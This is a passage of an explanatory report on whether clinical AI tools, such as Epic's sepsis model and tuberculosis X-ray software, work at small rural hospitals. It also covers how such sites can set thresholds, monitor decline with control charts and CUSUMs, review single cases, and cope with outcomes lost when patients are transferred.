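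This is mildly encouraging for a small hospital that sends its sickest patients elsewhere. But even the least busy of the nine hospitals had about 13,600 encounters a year, roughly 15 times as many as the invented small hospital. The study also covers a period of covid-19 and evaluates a version of the tool that Epic has since replaced.

In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested the second version on 227,091 encounters at four large US health systems. Its C-statistic ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version at the same sites. The new version was again weaker at the two sites that were purely referral centres for complex cases.

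Accuracy improved, but the sites still needed different alert thresholds. The tool scores each patient from 0 to 100. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, one health system had to set its threshold at 14 and another at 37. A hospital that copied the threshold of 37 could miss far more cases than it expected.

All four systems had also tuned the tool on their own past patients before switching it on, and Wong and colleagues say they cannot comment on how it performs without tuning. A small independent hospital has few sepsis cases to tune it with, so its tool may differ from the ones Wong and colleagues tested. In August 2025, by Epic's count, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, and more than 100 organisations were still using the old one.

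### Equipment, records and local practice

Lasko, Strobl and Stead (2024), in *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites*, argue that people should normally expect a model to be less accurate at a new site. One reason is that medical records reflect what staff do as well as what is wrong with the patient. The first version of Epic's sepsis tool, for example, used antibiotics as a predictor. If doctors at one hospital give antibiotics at the first suspicion of sepsis and doctors at another wait for test results, the same patient can get different scores at the two hospitals.

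Sometimes the obstacle is just that sites record the same treatment under different codes. *Cross-site transportability of an explainable artificial intelligence model for acute kidney injury prediction* (2020) describes a model tested at six sites, each of which used a different set of codes for the injected antibiotic vancomycin. Only the coding at the site where the model was trained seemed to give it a strong enough signal, so it largely missed the drug in patients who had received it elsewhere.

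Missing tests can also limit how well published results carry over. The second version of Epic's sepsis tool is unreliable in a patient's first hour unless a blood count is available, so Wong and colleagues had to exclude 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the site. At a hospital with a slow laboratory at night, an even larger share of cases could lack an early blood count, and the published accuracy figures do not cover those patients.

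Equipment also matters for tools that read scans. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Rural Spine Care* (Soin, Odonkor and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers developed and tested most spine-care models in urban settings, while rural scanners vary in quality and rural records may be incomplete. Its summary table has nine entries, covering both single studies and reviews, and none includes an external validation.

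The same outcome can mean different things at different sites. *Prolonged Length of Stay After Lung Resection* (2026) describes a model that predicts which patients will stay more than four days after lung surgery. The model was less accurate at another hospital. According to the paper, discharge rules, bed management and patients' support at home all affect what "more than four days" means. A remote hospital might keep a patient for an extra night because home is three hours away, which a model trained in a city could wrongly count as slow recovery.

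Comparing patients' ages and diagnoses may not be enough to establish that two places are similar. *Cross-Site Predictions of Readmission After Psychiatric Hospitalization With Mood or Psychotic Disorders* (2025) reports that models trained at one site generally did worse at others. Reweighting the data to make the patients more alike hardly helped, which suggests that something other than measured differences between patients was responsible.

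Transfer can also succeed. *Transporting an Artificial Intelligence Model to Predict Emergency Cesarean Delivery* (2021) reports that a hospital with little data benefited from a larger hospital's model after adjustments for differences in how the two recorded labour. "Little data" is relative, since the comparison models used 5,000 to 25,000 local records. But a small hospital can still check whether drugs, tests and units reach a tool in the correct form before the tool goes live, because this check needs no events.

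### Subgroups inside a good average

A tool can do well on average at a large hospital because the people it serves badly are rare there. Suppose 95% of the large hospital's sepsis patients live nearby, and the tool flags 82% of them. The other 5% arrive after long journeys, often at a later stage of illness, and the tool flags only 42%, so its overall sensitivity is 80%.

Suppose that 60% of sepsis patients at a remote hospital arrive after long journeys. If the tool is as accurate in each group as before, its overall sensitivity there is 58%. The large hospital's figure was correct for its own patients, and sensitivity is lower at the remote hospital only because the mix of patients is different.

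This problem is known as hidden stratification. With 400 sepsis cases a year, the large hospital would miss about 80, and only about 12 of those would be patients who had travelled a long way. Nobody would notice a pattern unless they compared results by travel time. Brown and Davis warn that models developed on urban patients may be based on too few people from rural subgroups and leave out exposures specific to rural life. A remote hospital can ask the supplier for results among patients like its own, and how many events those results are based on.

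### When staff use the tool differently

All four health systems that Wong and colleagues studied had used the first version of the tool for sepsis alerts before they installed the second. They kept the same routines for responding and changed only the model behind the alerts. A hospital that buys its first sepsis tool has no such routine, so the benefit is harder to predict even if the tool is just as accurate there.

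Responding to alerts also takes work. At the study's thresholds, staff would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who developed sepsis within the next 12 hours. Wong and colleagues suggest team huddles or bedside checks by nurses to sort true alerts from false ones. These are much harder to do on a ward with one nurse at night and a doctor on call at home. When the tool was right, it typically alerted staff 1.4 to 7.1 hours before clinicians first responded, depending on the site. A lead of 1.4 hours could disappear if nobody answers the alert promptly or the doctor has to drive in.

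The study was not designed to show whether the tool saved lives at the four systems, so there is no measured benefit to carry over.

### What researchers have tested in rural places

Testing AI directly in rural places would avoid much of this inference. Brown and Davis searched three research databases for peer-reviewed studies, indexed from January 2010 to April 2025, on building, testing or using AI in rural US health care. They found 2,792 records, read 228 studies in full and kept 26. Of these, 14 are about predictive models and 12 describe data systems or other research infrastructure.

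Most of the 14 studies stopped at designing and building a model, and only four dealt with any part of deployment. Two were implementation studies, one on detecting prediabetes and the other on managing heart disease risk, and both reported that limited money and technical resources made adoption difficult. Only one study was a geographic external validation, which tests a model in a different place from where it was developed. Its models predicted which injured patients would need a massive blood transfusion. Three others tested a model on patients from a later period.

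None of the 26 studies trained, tested or deployed generative AI, which produces text or images, in a rural setting. Brown and Davis also found no studies that used AI tools for radiology or pathology in rural care. Half of the studies reported too little data or a lack of reliable data sources as a limitation, and eight reported a lack of data science expertise.

Four studies compared rural and urban areas in some way. Two of them used rural and urban data on covid-19. One predicted where in West Virginia cases would rise, and the other how much care infected patients across a state would need. Brown and Davis report that the models did not always perform differently in rural and urban populations, but where the differences were statistically significant, the models did better in urban ones.

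The other two studies covered the transfusion models and a model of hospital stays after joint replacement. They compared results in a rural setting with previously published figures, found significant differences, and called for models fitted to particular regions and populations. Such comparisons are weaker evidence because the earlier studies may have chosen patients or defined outcomes differently. Four studies on three subjects are a reason to check for a rural disadvantage, but they are little help in estimating how large or common it is.

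The shortage of studies is not evidence that tools perform poorly in rural places. Rural hospitals have few cases and few analysts, so there would be few studies whether the tools worked well or badly. The search would also have missed any hospital that checked its own tool but did not publish the result. How well most tools work in rural care is unknown, so neither suppliers nor critics are justified in assuming an answer.

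### Local thresholds for tuberculosis software

Official guidance on software that reads chest X-rays for tuberculosis assumes that results will not carry over unchanged. The software scores each image, and people whose images score above a threshold have a laboratory test. The World Health Organization (WHO) has recommended such software since 2021, based on the three products then available. Newer versions of all three have since come out, according to EATG's *WHO approves six software products for the computer-aided detection of TB* (2025), a repost of WHO's announcement.

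WHO advises programmes to set the threshold locally and then keep monitoring the results. The Stop TB Partnership, an international alliance against tuberculosis, warns that no single threshold works equally well for every product, version and use.

WHO's *Determining the local calibration of computer-assisted detection (CAD) thresholds and other parameters* (2021) explains how to do this properly. A programme collects X-ray scores and laboratory results from the same people, works out the sensitivity and false-alarm rate at each possible threshold, and chooses one that fits its goals and budget. The toolkit bases its sample sizes on estimating sensitivity to within five percentage points. If the expected sensitivity is 90%, that requires about 138 confirmed cases, using the formula in the previous section. If one in 200 people screened has tuberculosis, a programme would have to screen nearly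 28,000 people, four times the population Central Montana Medical Center serves.

There are cheaper methods. The Stop TB Partnership's *Implementation Guide of Computer Aided Detection (CAD)* lists four strategies, from a full study to "set and forget". In *Computer-aided detection pragmatic threshold calibration in TB active case finding*, Carnimeo, Phillips and colleagues (2026) describe an intermediate strategy they used in Tondo, a district of Manila.

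Radiologists there had been referring 35% of the people they screened (224 of 641) for a laboratory test. The team ran earlier X-rays through the software and found that they would refer the same share with a threshold of 25. Two weeks after the software went into use, referrals had reached 37.5%, so the team raised the threshold to 28. Eight months later, after discussing the results with staff, they raised it to 32. Referrals then fell below 25%, and the share of people found to have tuberculosis fell from 4.9% to 4.2%. The fall in tuberculosis found might mean the higher threshold missed cases, but the team also screened in different neighbourhoods over time.

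Tondo has 69,000 people per square kilometre and a lot of tuberculosis, so its thresholds don't carry over to a low-density region. The method of matching a referral rate could, because it doesn't require any confirmed cases. With 641 X-rays, a rate of 35% has a 95% interval of about 31% to 39%. With 100 X-rays, the interval would be 26% to 45%, which is precise enough to avoid overloading the laboratory.

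This method sets how many people the software refers but does not ensure that it refers the right ones. The software and the radiologists could each refer 35% of people and choose largely different ones. A small programme could ask a distant radiologist to read a batch of images and compare the decisions one by one, which also requires no confirmed cases. Disagreements would show which images need a second look, but not which decision was right.

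A small place still needs laboratory results, its own or another place's, to estimate how many cases a threshold misses. *Computer-aided detection thresholds for digital chest radiography interpretation in tuberculosis diagnostic algorithms* (Vanobberghen, Keter and Jacobs, 2024) concludes that programmes screening whole populations can use existing tuberculosis prevalence surveys to choose thresholds. This works best if the survey used the same version of the software and included people from similar places.

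### General-purpose language models

A general-purpose language model is trained on very large amounts of text and can write, summarise and answer questions. Hospitals use these models to draft notes, and suppliers also offer them for sorting patients by urgency and giving advice.

There is little rural evidence on these uses. KFF Health News' *Patients Wary of Governments, Companies Pushing AI as a Rural Healthcare Solution* (2026) describes a clinic in Valentine, Nebraska, that uses AI to write notes from recorded appointments. The clinic surveyed its clinicians before and after adopting the tool, which its head of technology says helped reduce burnout. This is useful evidence about the clinicians' experience, but it does not show how accurate the notes were.

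States are now using a $50 billion federal rural health programme to pay for more such tools, but what anyone learns from them will depend on the reporting rules. KFF Health News found that Vermont requires organisations to report only how many clinicians and patients its note-writing tools serve, while Texas will require organisations to track cost savings.

Until there is more direct evidence, it helps to ask what information a task requires. A language model can recognise vancomycin under a brand name or in a misspelt note, so it may avoid the coding problem that made the kidney model fail. Writing a note depends mainly on what people said in the room. A careful test in a city clinic is therefore fairly good evidence of how the model would perform in a rural one, if the accents, languages and recording quality are similar.

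Advice and triage depend much more on local facts. "Have a scan today" is reasonable if the scanner is ten minutes away. If it is three hours away and snow has closed the road, the patient may need treatment first or a transfer by air. A model without this information can give advice that is medically correct but impossible to follow. Qian Huang, a rural health researcher, told KFF Health News that developers usually test AI at large academic hospitals and train it on urban patients, who may not face obstacles such as a lack of transport. Staff could give the model a list of local services, drugs in stock and travel times, but someone would have to keep it up to date.

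Agreement with medical guidelines is only partly reassuring, because local conditions differ. Soin and colleagues cite a review of 31 studies of generative AI for low back pain, which found good agreement with clinical guidance but also inaccurate and invented answers. Even advice that matches the guidance may be hard to follow where the nearest physiotherapist is far away. And if staff ask a language model for a patient's risk of sepsis, it has no special knowledge of how common sepsis is locally.

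Small sites can test an AI's advice without waiting for real events. A rural doctor could write 30 realistic cases, including some with closed roads or no specialist nearby, and grade the answers in an afternoon. If none of the 30 answers contained a dangerous error, the 95% interval for the rate of dangerous errors on similar cases would still reach 11%.

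## Noticing errors and decline when cases are few

Once in use, a tool may make rare, serious errors that testing did not reveal, or it may become less accurate. Suppose staff eventually learn every patient's outcome, so that the small number of cases is the only obstacle to noticing either problem.

### The rule of three

A clinic's note-writing tool has drafted 300 notes. A doctor has checked each one carefully and found no serious errors. If the true rate of serious errors were 1 in 100, there would still be about a 5% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of finding none in 300 notes, so the clinic cannot rule out a rate that high.

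After n uses without an error, the true error rate could be as high as about 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend this rule to surgeons for samples of more than 30. The rule comes from solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 for the error rate p. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and that of 1 − p is about −p when p is small, so np is about 3. To rule out an error rate of 1 in 1,000, the clinic would need about 3,000 notes without an error.

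The rule gives a worst case. In *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, Quigley, Revie and Dawson propose 2/(5n) as a best estimate when no events have been seen in n cases, which is 1 in 750 for the 300 notes. This estimate is easy to over-interpret. In one of their examples, the risk of a preventable sepsis death, estimated from a national audit, is 1%, and a hospital that has changed its procedures then sees no such deaths in 50 patients. The formula gives 0.8%, which they take as a sign that the risk has fallen. But if the risk had stayed at 1%, the hospital would still have had about a 60% chance of seeing no deaths in 50 patients.

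Both formulas also assume that someone looked for errors. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises asking how thorough the search for harm was before interpreting a count of zero. If doctors signed the 300 notes after only a quick glance, the rule of three does not apply.

### How long a decline takes to show

Noticing a decline is harder than noticing a new kind of error, because a sepsis tool misses some patients even when it works as expected. Staff have to tell extra misses from bad luck. For a single planned test, the number of events they need is approximately

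n = (1.645 √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁)))² / (p₀ − p₁)²

where p₀ is the acceptable sensitivity and p₁ is the reduced sensitivity they want to detect. The 1.645 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%, counting only falls in sensitivity. The 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a fall to p₁, which statisticians call 80% power.

For a fall from 80% to 70%, the numerator is (0.658 + 0.386)², or 1.09. Dividing by 0.1² gives 109 events. The table applies this to the two invented hospitals, which see 20 and 400 sepsis cases a year.

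| Sensitivity falls from 80% to | Events needed | Small hospital | Large hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | about 420 | 21 years | just over a year |
| 70% | 109 | about 5½ years | a little over 3 months |
| 60% | 29 | about 17 months | under 4 weeks |
| 50% | 13 | about 8 months | 12 days |

The approximation is rough in the last row but good for 29 events. With 29 events, the hospital would investigate if the tool missed ten or more. An exact calculation shows that this rule has a 5% risk of a false alarm and a 79% chance of catching a fall to 60%.

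These figures compare the tool with a fixed standard. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this from comparing the tool with its own earlier performance, which a hospital also has to measure. Detecting a fall in sensitivity from 80% to 70% by the second method takes about 231 events before the change and 231 after it, which would take the small hospital 23 years. The hospital would do much better to choose a minimum sensitivity and test the tool against that.

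Decline also takes longer to notice when outcomes arrive late. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) describes a simulated mental-health tool that handled 300 cases a day. A monitor raised an alarm soon after the decline began when outcomes were known immediately, but raised none when they arrived a month late. The simulation covered only about five weeks, however.

### Control charts and repeated checks

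Five and a half years is too long to wait for a single look at the results, but checking more often raises the risk of a false alarm. If the small hospital repeats its earlier check every year, investigating whenever the tool flags 12 or fewer of 20 cases, the risk of at least one false alarm rises from 3% for a single check to 28% over ten years.

Control charts, which come from factory quality control, are a way to manage this. Feng, Phillips and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement*, explain that such charts separate ordinary variation from variation with a special cause, such as a new treatment guideline. A basic chart for sensitivity works like this:

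1. Draw a line at the expected value, here 80%.
2. Draw a lower limit, commonly three standard errors below it.
3. Plot the sensitivity for each period and investigate any point below the limit.

With 20 cases a year, the standard error is about 9 percentage points and the limit is 53%, so the small hospital would investigate if the tool flagged ten cases or fewer. False alarms would be very rare. But if sensitivity fell to 60%, each year's point would have a one in four chance of falling below the limit. The large hospital could plot a point every month, and each point would have a nearly even chance of doing so.

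A chart of this kind treats each period separately, so two mediocre years in a row count for nothing. A cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, carries the evidence forward from case to case. Staff could keep a simple one on paper:

1. Start with a total of zero.
2. After each confirmed sepsis case, add two points if the tool missed it or subtract one if the tool flagged it.
3. If the total drops below zero, reset it to zero, so that a long good run cannot hide a later decline.
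4. Investigate when the total reaches a threshold chosen in advance, then start again from zero.

Suppose staff keep a running total, adding two points for each case the tool misses and subtracting one for each it catches, and investigate when the total reaches six. If the tool misses a case, catches one, misses two, catches one and misses another, the total goes from 2 to 1, 3, 5, 4 and 6, so staff investigate after the sixth case. Formal versions set the points by how much a decline in the tool's performance changes the probability of a miss and of a catch. Two points to one suits a fall in the share of cases caught from 80% to about 50%. For a fall from 80% to 60%, the best ratio is about 2.4 to one.

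Choosing a threshold means balancing late detection against false alarms. The table gives the average wait for an alarm under the two-to-one scoring, starting from a total of zero.

| Threshold and true sensitivity | Sepsis cases until alarm | Small hospital | Large hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 points, still 80% (false alarm) | 91 | 4½ years | 12 weeks |
| 6 points, down to 70% | 30 | 18 months | 4 weeks |
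| 6 points, down to 60% | 15 | 9 months | 2 weeks |
| 10 points, still 80% (false alarm) | 658 | 33 years | 20 months |
| 10 points, down to 70% | 89 | 4½ years | 12 weeks |
| 10 points, down to 60% | 32 | 19 months | 4 weeks |

With a threshold of six, the large hospital would have a false alarm about every 12 weeks, and staff might soon stop taking alarms seriously. The small hospital would have one every four and a half years, so a small site can use a more sensitive chart than a large one. Many of the small site's alarms may still be false, since real declines could be even rarer than false alarms, but staff would only have to review a handful of cases each time.

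The design of a chart can greatly affect whether it raises an alarm. In *Development of a Charting Method to Monitor the Individual Performance of Surgeons*, one type of CUSUM chart raised no alarm about a surgeon's operating times, while another raised four, the first at the 52nd operation. *KAISEN* (2026), a study of auditing methods for clinical risk models, tested CUSUM charts on 48 data streams with an artificially introduced decline. At the middle of three thresholds, the charts detected 40 of the declines, but they detected all 16 with one random starting number for the simulation and only 9 of 16 with another. Stricter thresholds reduced false alarms but delayed detection. The paper recommends no default threshold because the right one depends on the false-alarm rate a site will accept and on local data from a period when the tool was working normally.

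A small site rarely has much of that data. Sibanda and Sibanda (2007), in *The CUSUM chart method as a tool for continuous monitoring*, used four years of births to set the expected rate of newborns in poor condition, then monitored the fifth year. If the small hospital assumes a sensitivity of 80% when it has always been 70%, its chart will probably raise an alarm even though nothing has changed. The alarm is still useful because it suggests that sensitivity is lower than assumed, provided staff don't waste time looking for a recent cause.

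Another way to limit false alarms is to fix the number of checks in advance and make each one stricter. *Sequential Certification of Threshold Decisions in Rare-Event Risk Prediction* (2026) does this with intervals wide enough to cover all the planned checks at once. In a simpler version, a hospital that plans five checks could allow a 1% risk of a false alarm at each. Detecting a fall from 80% to 60% at any one check would then take about 45 events instead of 29.

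### Watching a tool without outcomes

Some faults show up in data that every admission produces, whether or not the patient has sepsis. *Phorecaster365* (2026), a design for forecasting drug sales, lists checks for such faults, and these checks would suit a hospital equally well. Staff or software can look for missing data, changed units, unexpected categories and implausible predictions before any outcome is known.

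Small numbers are much less of a problem here. Suppose 5% of patients normally lack a blood count when the sepsis tool scores them, and a fault in the laboratory connection raises this to 20%. The hospital could check patients in batches of 27 and investigate whenever four or more lack a blood count. About 82% of the time, this would catch the fault in the first full batch after it began. The small hospital admits 27 patients every 11 days, so it would have a false alarm about once every eight months.

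Changes in alert rates take a little longer to detect. The tool normally flags 104 of the small hospital's 900 patients a year, or 11.6%. By the formula above, it would take about 156 admissions, or two months, to detect that this rate had halved.

A hospital can detect changes in the software without statistics. It can record the date of every update and, if the supplier allows it, run a fixed set of, say, 50 past admissions through the tool each time. If the tool normally gives the same score for the same record, any difference in the scores proves that something has changed, though not whether the change is for the better.

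None of these checks measures accuracy. If a ski resort opened nearby and the average age of patients dropped by eight years, a chart of patients' ages would raise an alarm. But the tool's prediction for a 40-year-old with a given set of readings would be as good as ever if that patient were as likely to have sepsis as before. Conversely, if doctors started treating infections earlier and fewer of them turned into sepsis, the tool would overestimate patients' risk. Charts of the inputs would not reveal this, because patients could arrive with the same ages and readings as before.

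A steady alert rate can also mislead, since a tool may flag the usual number of patients but the wrong ones. *Monitoring Methodology for an AI Tool for Breast Cancer Screening* describes a method with the same weakness. It compares the spread of the tool's results with a reference spread, because confirmed diagnoses arrive too late for ordinary control charts. Checking individual results against other models is more informative. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI describes comparing a tool that detects bleeding in the brain with five independent models and treating disagreement as a sign of uncertainty. This check misses any error that all six models make.

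### Few labels and few events

Dolin and colleagues make the fullest case for formal monitoring. They cite a review that found only 9% of AI health tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for surveillance after release. They describe current monitoring as manual, sporadic and reactive, and want hospitals to use tests with stated risks of false alarms and missed declines. A hospital would first test whether its data had changed. If so, it would test whether accuracy had fallen, then look for the patients affected.

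They also want these tests to need few labels, their term for reference outcomes, because labels are often late or expensive. One approach is to choose which cases to label. Suppose a doctor needs 20 minutes to tell from the records whether a patient had sepsis. Checking all 900 admissions would take 300 hours a year. If software could pick the 200 records most worth checking, the doctor might find most of the 20 cases in 67 hours.

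That saving matters to a small hospital, but it does not increase the number of cases beyond 20. Dolin and colleagues note in their table of performance measures that the usual test for sensitivity requires a large number of positive cases. Many methods of choosing records also favour cases where the model's predictions are uncertain, so they may overlook the most worrying misses, which are patients the tool confidently rated as low-risk. A hospital using such a method would need to add some low-risk patients at random.

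Another approach is to use a substitute outcome that arrives sooner or costs less to establish. A substitute that is also more common helps when the original outcome is rare. If 100 patients a year at the small hospital start antibiotics for a suspected infection, the hospital would have 100 events a year instead of 20, and could detect a fall in sensitivity from 80% to 70% in about 13 months. But it would be measuring how well the tool predicts antibiotic treatment. And since an alert may itself prompt a doctor to start antibiotics, the tool could appear accurate because staff acted on its alerts. Dolin and colleagues acknowledge that substitutes can be noisy and become less reliable over time.

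Tracking overall accuracy hides the failures that matter most, even though it uses all 900 admissions. If the tool's sensitivity fell from 80% to 40%, its overall accuracy would fall only from 89.8% to 88.9%, which is well within a year's chance variation.

Stating error rates is still worthwhile, because a hospital that knows its yearly test has only a one in four chance of catching a serious decline will not treat a pass as proof that no such decline has occurred. But stating them does not make a yearly test of 20 cases any less weak, and Dolin and colleagues list detecting gradual decline from limited data as an unsolved problem. Their position paper is about predictive models and does not cover tools that write text.

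### Reviewing single cases

A small hospital with only 20 sepsis cases a year can study each one in depth, which a large hospital would find difficult. The tool misses about four of the 20. For each miss, staff can ask what data the tool received, what score it gave and why.

Suppose a fault in how the hospital records temperatures makes the tool miss every patient whose temperature a nurse enters by hand, and nurses do this for a tenth of sepsis patients. Sensitivity falls from 80% to 72%. By the formula above, a statistical test would need about 168 events to detect the drop, which would take more than eight years at the small hospital. But there is an 88% chance that the fault affects at least one of the year's 20 sepsis patients. A reviewer who notices the missing temperature in that patient's record could find the fault within a year.

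A single case gives almost no information about how often an error occurs. One error of a given kind in 900 admissions is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1 in 36,000 to 1 in 160. Drug regulators face the same limit, and according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, their guidance advises against using voluntary reports to estimate how common a side effect is. Once staff understand what caused an error, however, they can often count how many patients were exposed to that cause. The hospital could search all 900 records, including those of patients who never had sepsis, for temperatures entered by hand.

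A reviewer who looks hard enough can find something unusual about almost any patient, and may wrongly blame a miss on it. Some misses have no cause beyond the ordinary limits of prediction. Staff can test an explanation by correcting the suspect entry and running the case again. If the score does not change, the entry probably did not cause the miss.

For tools that write text, the main method is reviewing samples. Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health*, argue that complaints and serious incidents are unlikely to be enough to monitor such tools, and recommend combining automated tests with expert review. Most of them work for Google, which sells these models, but their argument is against relying on users to report problems. A clinic that checked ten randomly chosen notes a week would check 520 in a year. If none contained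 a serious error, the rule of three would put the upper limit on the serious error rate at about 1 in 170 notes.

### A fault reported by a village post office

A well-documented example of a small site revealing a software fault comes from accounting software rather than AI. The UK Post Office kept its branch accounts on Horizon, a system supplied by Fujitsu. According to the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025), in October 2015 a postmistress in Dalmellington, Scotland, was also running outreach services in the villages of Bellsbank and Carsphairn. She transferred £8,000 from her main branch to an outreach branch. Horizon recorded the money arriving four times, so the outreach branch appeared to be £24,000 short.

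She reported it, and Fujitsu found that it could reproduce the fault at will. Jenkins (2015) explains in *Duplicate Remittances* that if Horizon logged a user out during certain tasks, it kept a record of the unfinished task. When the next user entered a cash transfer by hand, Horizon wrongly treated the transfer as unfinished too, and each press of the Enter key recorded it again. Transfers entered by hand were usually between main and outreach branches, so most branches would rarely have seen the fault.

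*Outreach rems* (Chambers, 2015) lists three other branches affected the month before Dalmellington. Jenkins reports that branches seem to have assumed they had typed the amount wrongly and asked for a correction. The corrections fixed their accounts but not the fault, which he thought had probably been there since 2010.

The single case exposed the mechanism, but finding out how often it had happened took central records, because no branch could have worked that out from its own accounts. A search of the previous two months found four other occurrences, and a search of earlier files back to May found four more. A later search of the archive found 112 in total, according to an email chain (Houghton, 2016) in *Dalmellington error in Horizon / problemswithpol*.

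Other Horizon faults were much harder for branches to spot. The High Court (2019) describes one in 2010 that affected about 60 branches. A discrepancy disappeared from the branch's screen but remained in the central accounts, and the operator got no message about it. In 2006, a Fujitsu employee wrote that another fault had "been around for years" and affected several sites most weeks. The judge found no sign that anyone had told the branches. An operator who encountered it would have had little reason to suspect the software.

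Robert Worden, the Post Office's expert witness, also argued in court from how rarely one bug had occurred. He started from 16 known occurrences among about three million monthly branch accounts, as Post Office Scandal's *This guy should never be let near a witness-box again* recounts. That rate, about 1 in 190,000, makes the bug an unlikely explanation for a shortfall picked at random. But it is a poor guide to a particular branch whose records fit the bug, such as Dalmellington, where the postmistress had a printed receipt for each of the four transfers.

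## Outcomes recorded elsewhere or not at all

Control charts and case reviews work only if staff eventually learn which patients had sepsis. Staff at a remote hospital may never find out, because doctors elsewhere diagnosed it and did not report back, or because nobody diagnosed it.

### How outcomes go missing

Many patients leave a rural hospital before doctors know what is wrong with them. Wymore, Santos León and colleagues (2026) studied 23 emergency departments in the rural Midwest that shared a telemedicine service in *The association between interhospital transfer and sepsis guideline adherence*. Of 1,191 patients with sepsis, 359 (30%) were transferred to another hospital. These patients were sicker than those who stayed, and doctors less often knew where their infection had started. The true share of transfers was probably higher, because the researchers lacked data on patients sent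 to hospitals outside the network and had to exclude them. A small hospital will struggle to follow such patients if a research team with trained record reviewers could not.

US quality reporting does little to help hospitals learn the outcomes of patients they transfer. Stratis Health's *Emergency Department Transfer Communications (EDTC) Data Specifications Manual* (2026) defines a measure designed with small rural hospitals in mind. It checks whether eight items, such as allergies and test results, reached the next facility promptly, but not whether a final diagnosis came back. The manual also notes that most national quality measures leave out transferred patients.

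Whether the first hospital hears back about a patient it has transferred tends to depend on local habit. *Evaluation of the interhospital patient transfer* (Spering, Bieler and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of German trauma centres, about a third of which replied. In it, 75% of receiving centres said they regularly sent discharge letters back, but only 55% of transferring hospitals said they often got them. In Malawi, 14 of 22 district hospitals received occasional feedback or none after referring surgical patients, according to *Using Network and Complexity Theories to Understand the Functionality of Referral Systems*. *Successes and Challenges of Optimal Trauma Care for Rural Family Physicians* reports that some rural doctors in Kansas get daily updates or discharge papers on the patients they transfer.

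Even when both hospitals keep good records, someone has to match them. The German trauma registry had no common case number, so Spering and colleagues could not link a patient's record at the first hospital to the one at the second.

Sometimes there is no outcome to retrieve. A doubtful scan may need a specialist to settle it, but Soin and colleagues report that 80% of US counties have no neurosurgeon. In *Rural Emergency 360°*, a Quebec study, only two of the 26 rural emergency departments were within 75 km of a higher-level trauma centre.

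Patients may also give up on distant appointments. Medical Xpress (2015) describes a study of about 12,000 Medicare patients admitted to hospital between 2000 and 2010, about 4,000 of them rural. The public radio station HPPR reports that the rural patients were almost 20% less likely to have follow-up care within 30 days. The study did not establish why, though other research suggests transport is a reason. If a tool rates a patient as low-risk and the patient never comes back, the hospital may count the prediction as correct even though nobody has checked it.

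### Why waiting does not help

A hospital with few cases can wait for more, but waiting does not help with missing outcomes, because the outcomes of new cases go missing in the same way.

Suppose that in two years the small hospital has 40 sepsis cases, and its tool flags 30 of them. When the tool flags a patient, staff order tests, so the diagnosis enters the hospital's own records. Six of the ten missed patients get worse and leave for a distant hospital, which diagnoses sepsis and never reports it back. The small hospital's records therefore contain only 34 cases, 30 of them flagged. The tool's sensitivity appears to be 88%, but it is actually 75%.

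| What the hospital knows | After 2 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Every outcome | 30 of 40: 75% (interval 60% to 86%) | 300 of 400: 75% (71% to 79%) |
| No outcomes for six in ten missed cases | 30 of 34: 88% (73% to 95%) | 300 of 340: 88% (84% to 91%) |

After two years, the interval in the second row is wide enough to include the true value. After 20 years it is too narrow, so the extra data have only made the hospital more confident in a wrong figure.

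Missing outcomes can also hide a decline. If the tool's true sensitivity fell to 60% and the same share of misses were absent from the hospital's records, the sensitivity calculated from those records would be 79%. A hospital that expected 80% would not notice the drop, even with a carefully kept control chart.

Missing outcomes can also make sensitivity look too low. If alerts prompt staff to transfer patients quickly, the hospital may lose track of cases the tool correctly flagged. With 15 of the 30 flagged cases missing and all ten misses on record, the sensitivity would appear to be 60%. A hospital therefore needs to know which patients leave, as well as how many.

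### What the corrections assume

Statisticians call this problem partial verification, because only some of the patients have a reference outcome. It can distort results a good deal. In *Statistical methods for evaluating the fine needle aspiration cytology procedure*, a needle test for breast cancer appeared to have a sensitivity of 97%, but two standard corrections reduced it to 86% and 87%.

The best-known correction, by Begg and Greenes, fills the gap using patients whose outcomes are known. It assumes that, among patients with the same test result, those with a known outcome are typical of those without one. At the small hospital, it would work like this:

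1. In two years the hospital admits 1,800 patients, and the tool does not flag 1,594 of them.
2. Of those 1,594, the hospital transfers 150 and never hears what happened to them. It knows the outcomes of the other 1,444, four of whom had sepsis.
3. Four in 1,444 is about 0.28%. Applying that rate to the 150 transferred patients adds 0.4 of a case.
4. The corrected sensitivity is 30 out of 34.4, or 87%.

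The correction makes almost no difference. Six of the 150 transferred patients (4%) actually had sepsis, about 14 times the rate among those who stayed. The hospital transferred these patients because they were getting worse, so the rate among those who stayed is a poor estimate of theirs.

A more careful version compares transferred patients with equally sick patients who stayed. This works if the hospital has recorded everything that links sepsis to the decision to transfer, and if enough very sick patients stay, which they may not. In Wymore and colleagues' study, the 23 hospitals kept 21 of the 68 sepsis patients with the most severe organ failure, an average of less than one each over almost three years.

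Another option is multiple imputation, which fills in each missing outcome several times with plausible values, then combines the results so that the final interval reflects the uncertainty in those values. *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies*, a review of methods, reports that multiple imputation works better than the simpler corrections when samples are small or many outcomes are missing. But the method requires analysts to know why outcomes are missing, and it usually relies on the same comparison with patients whose outcomes are known.

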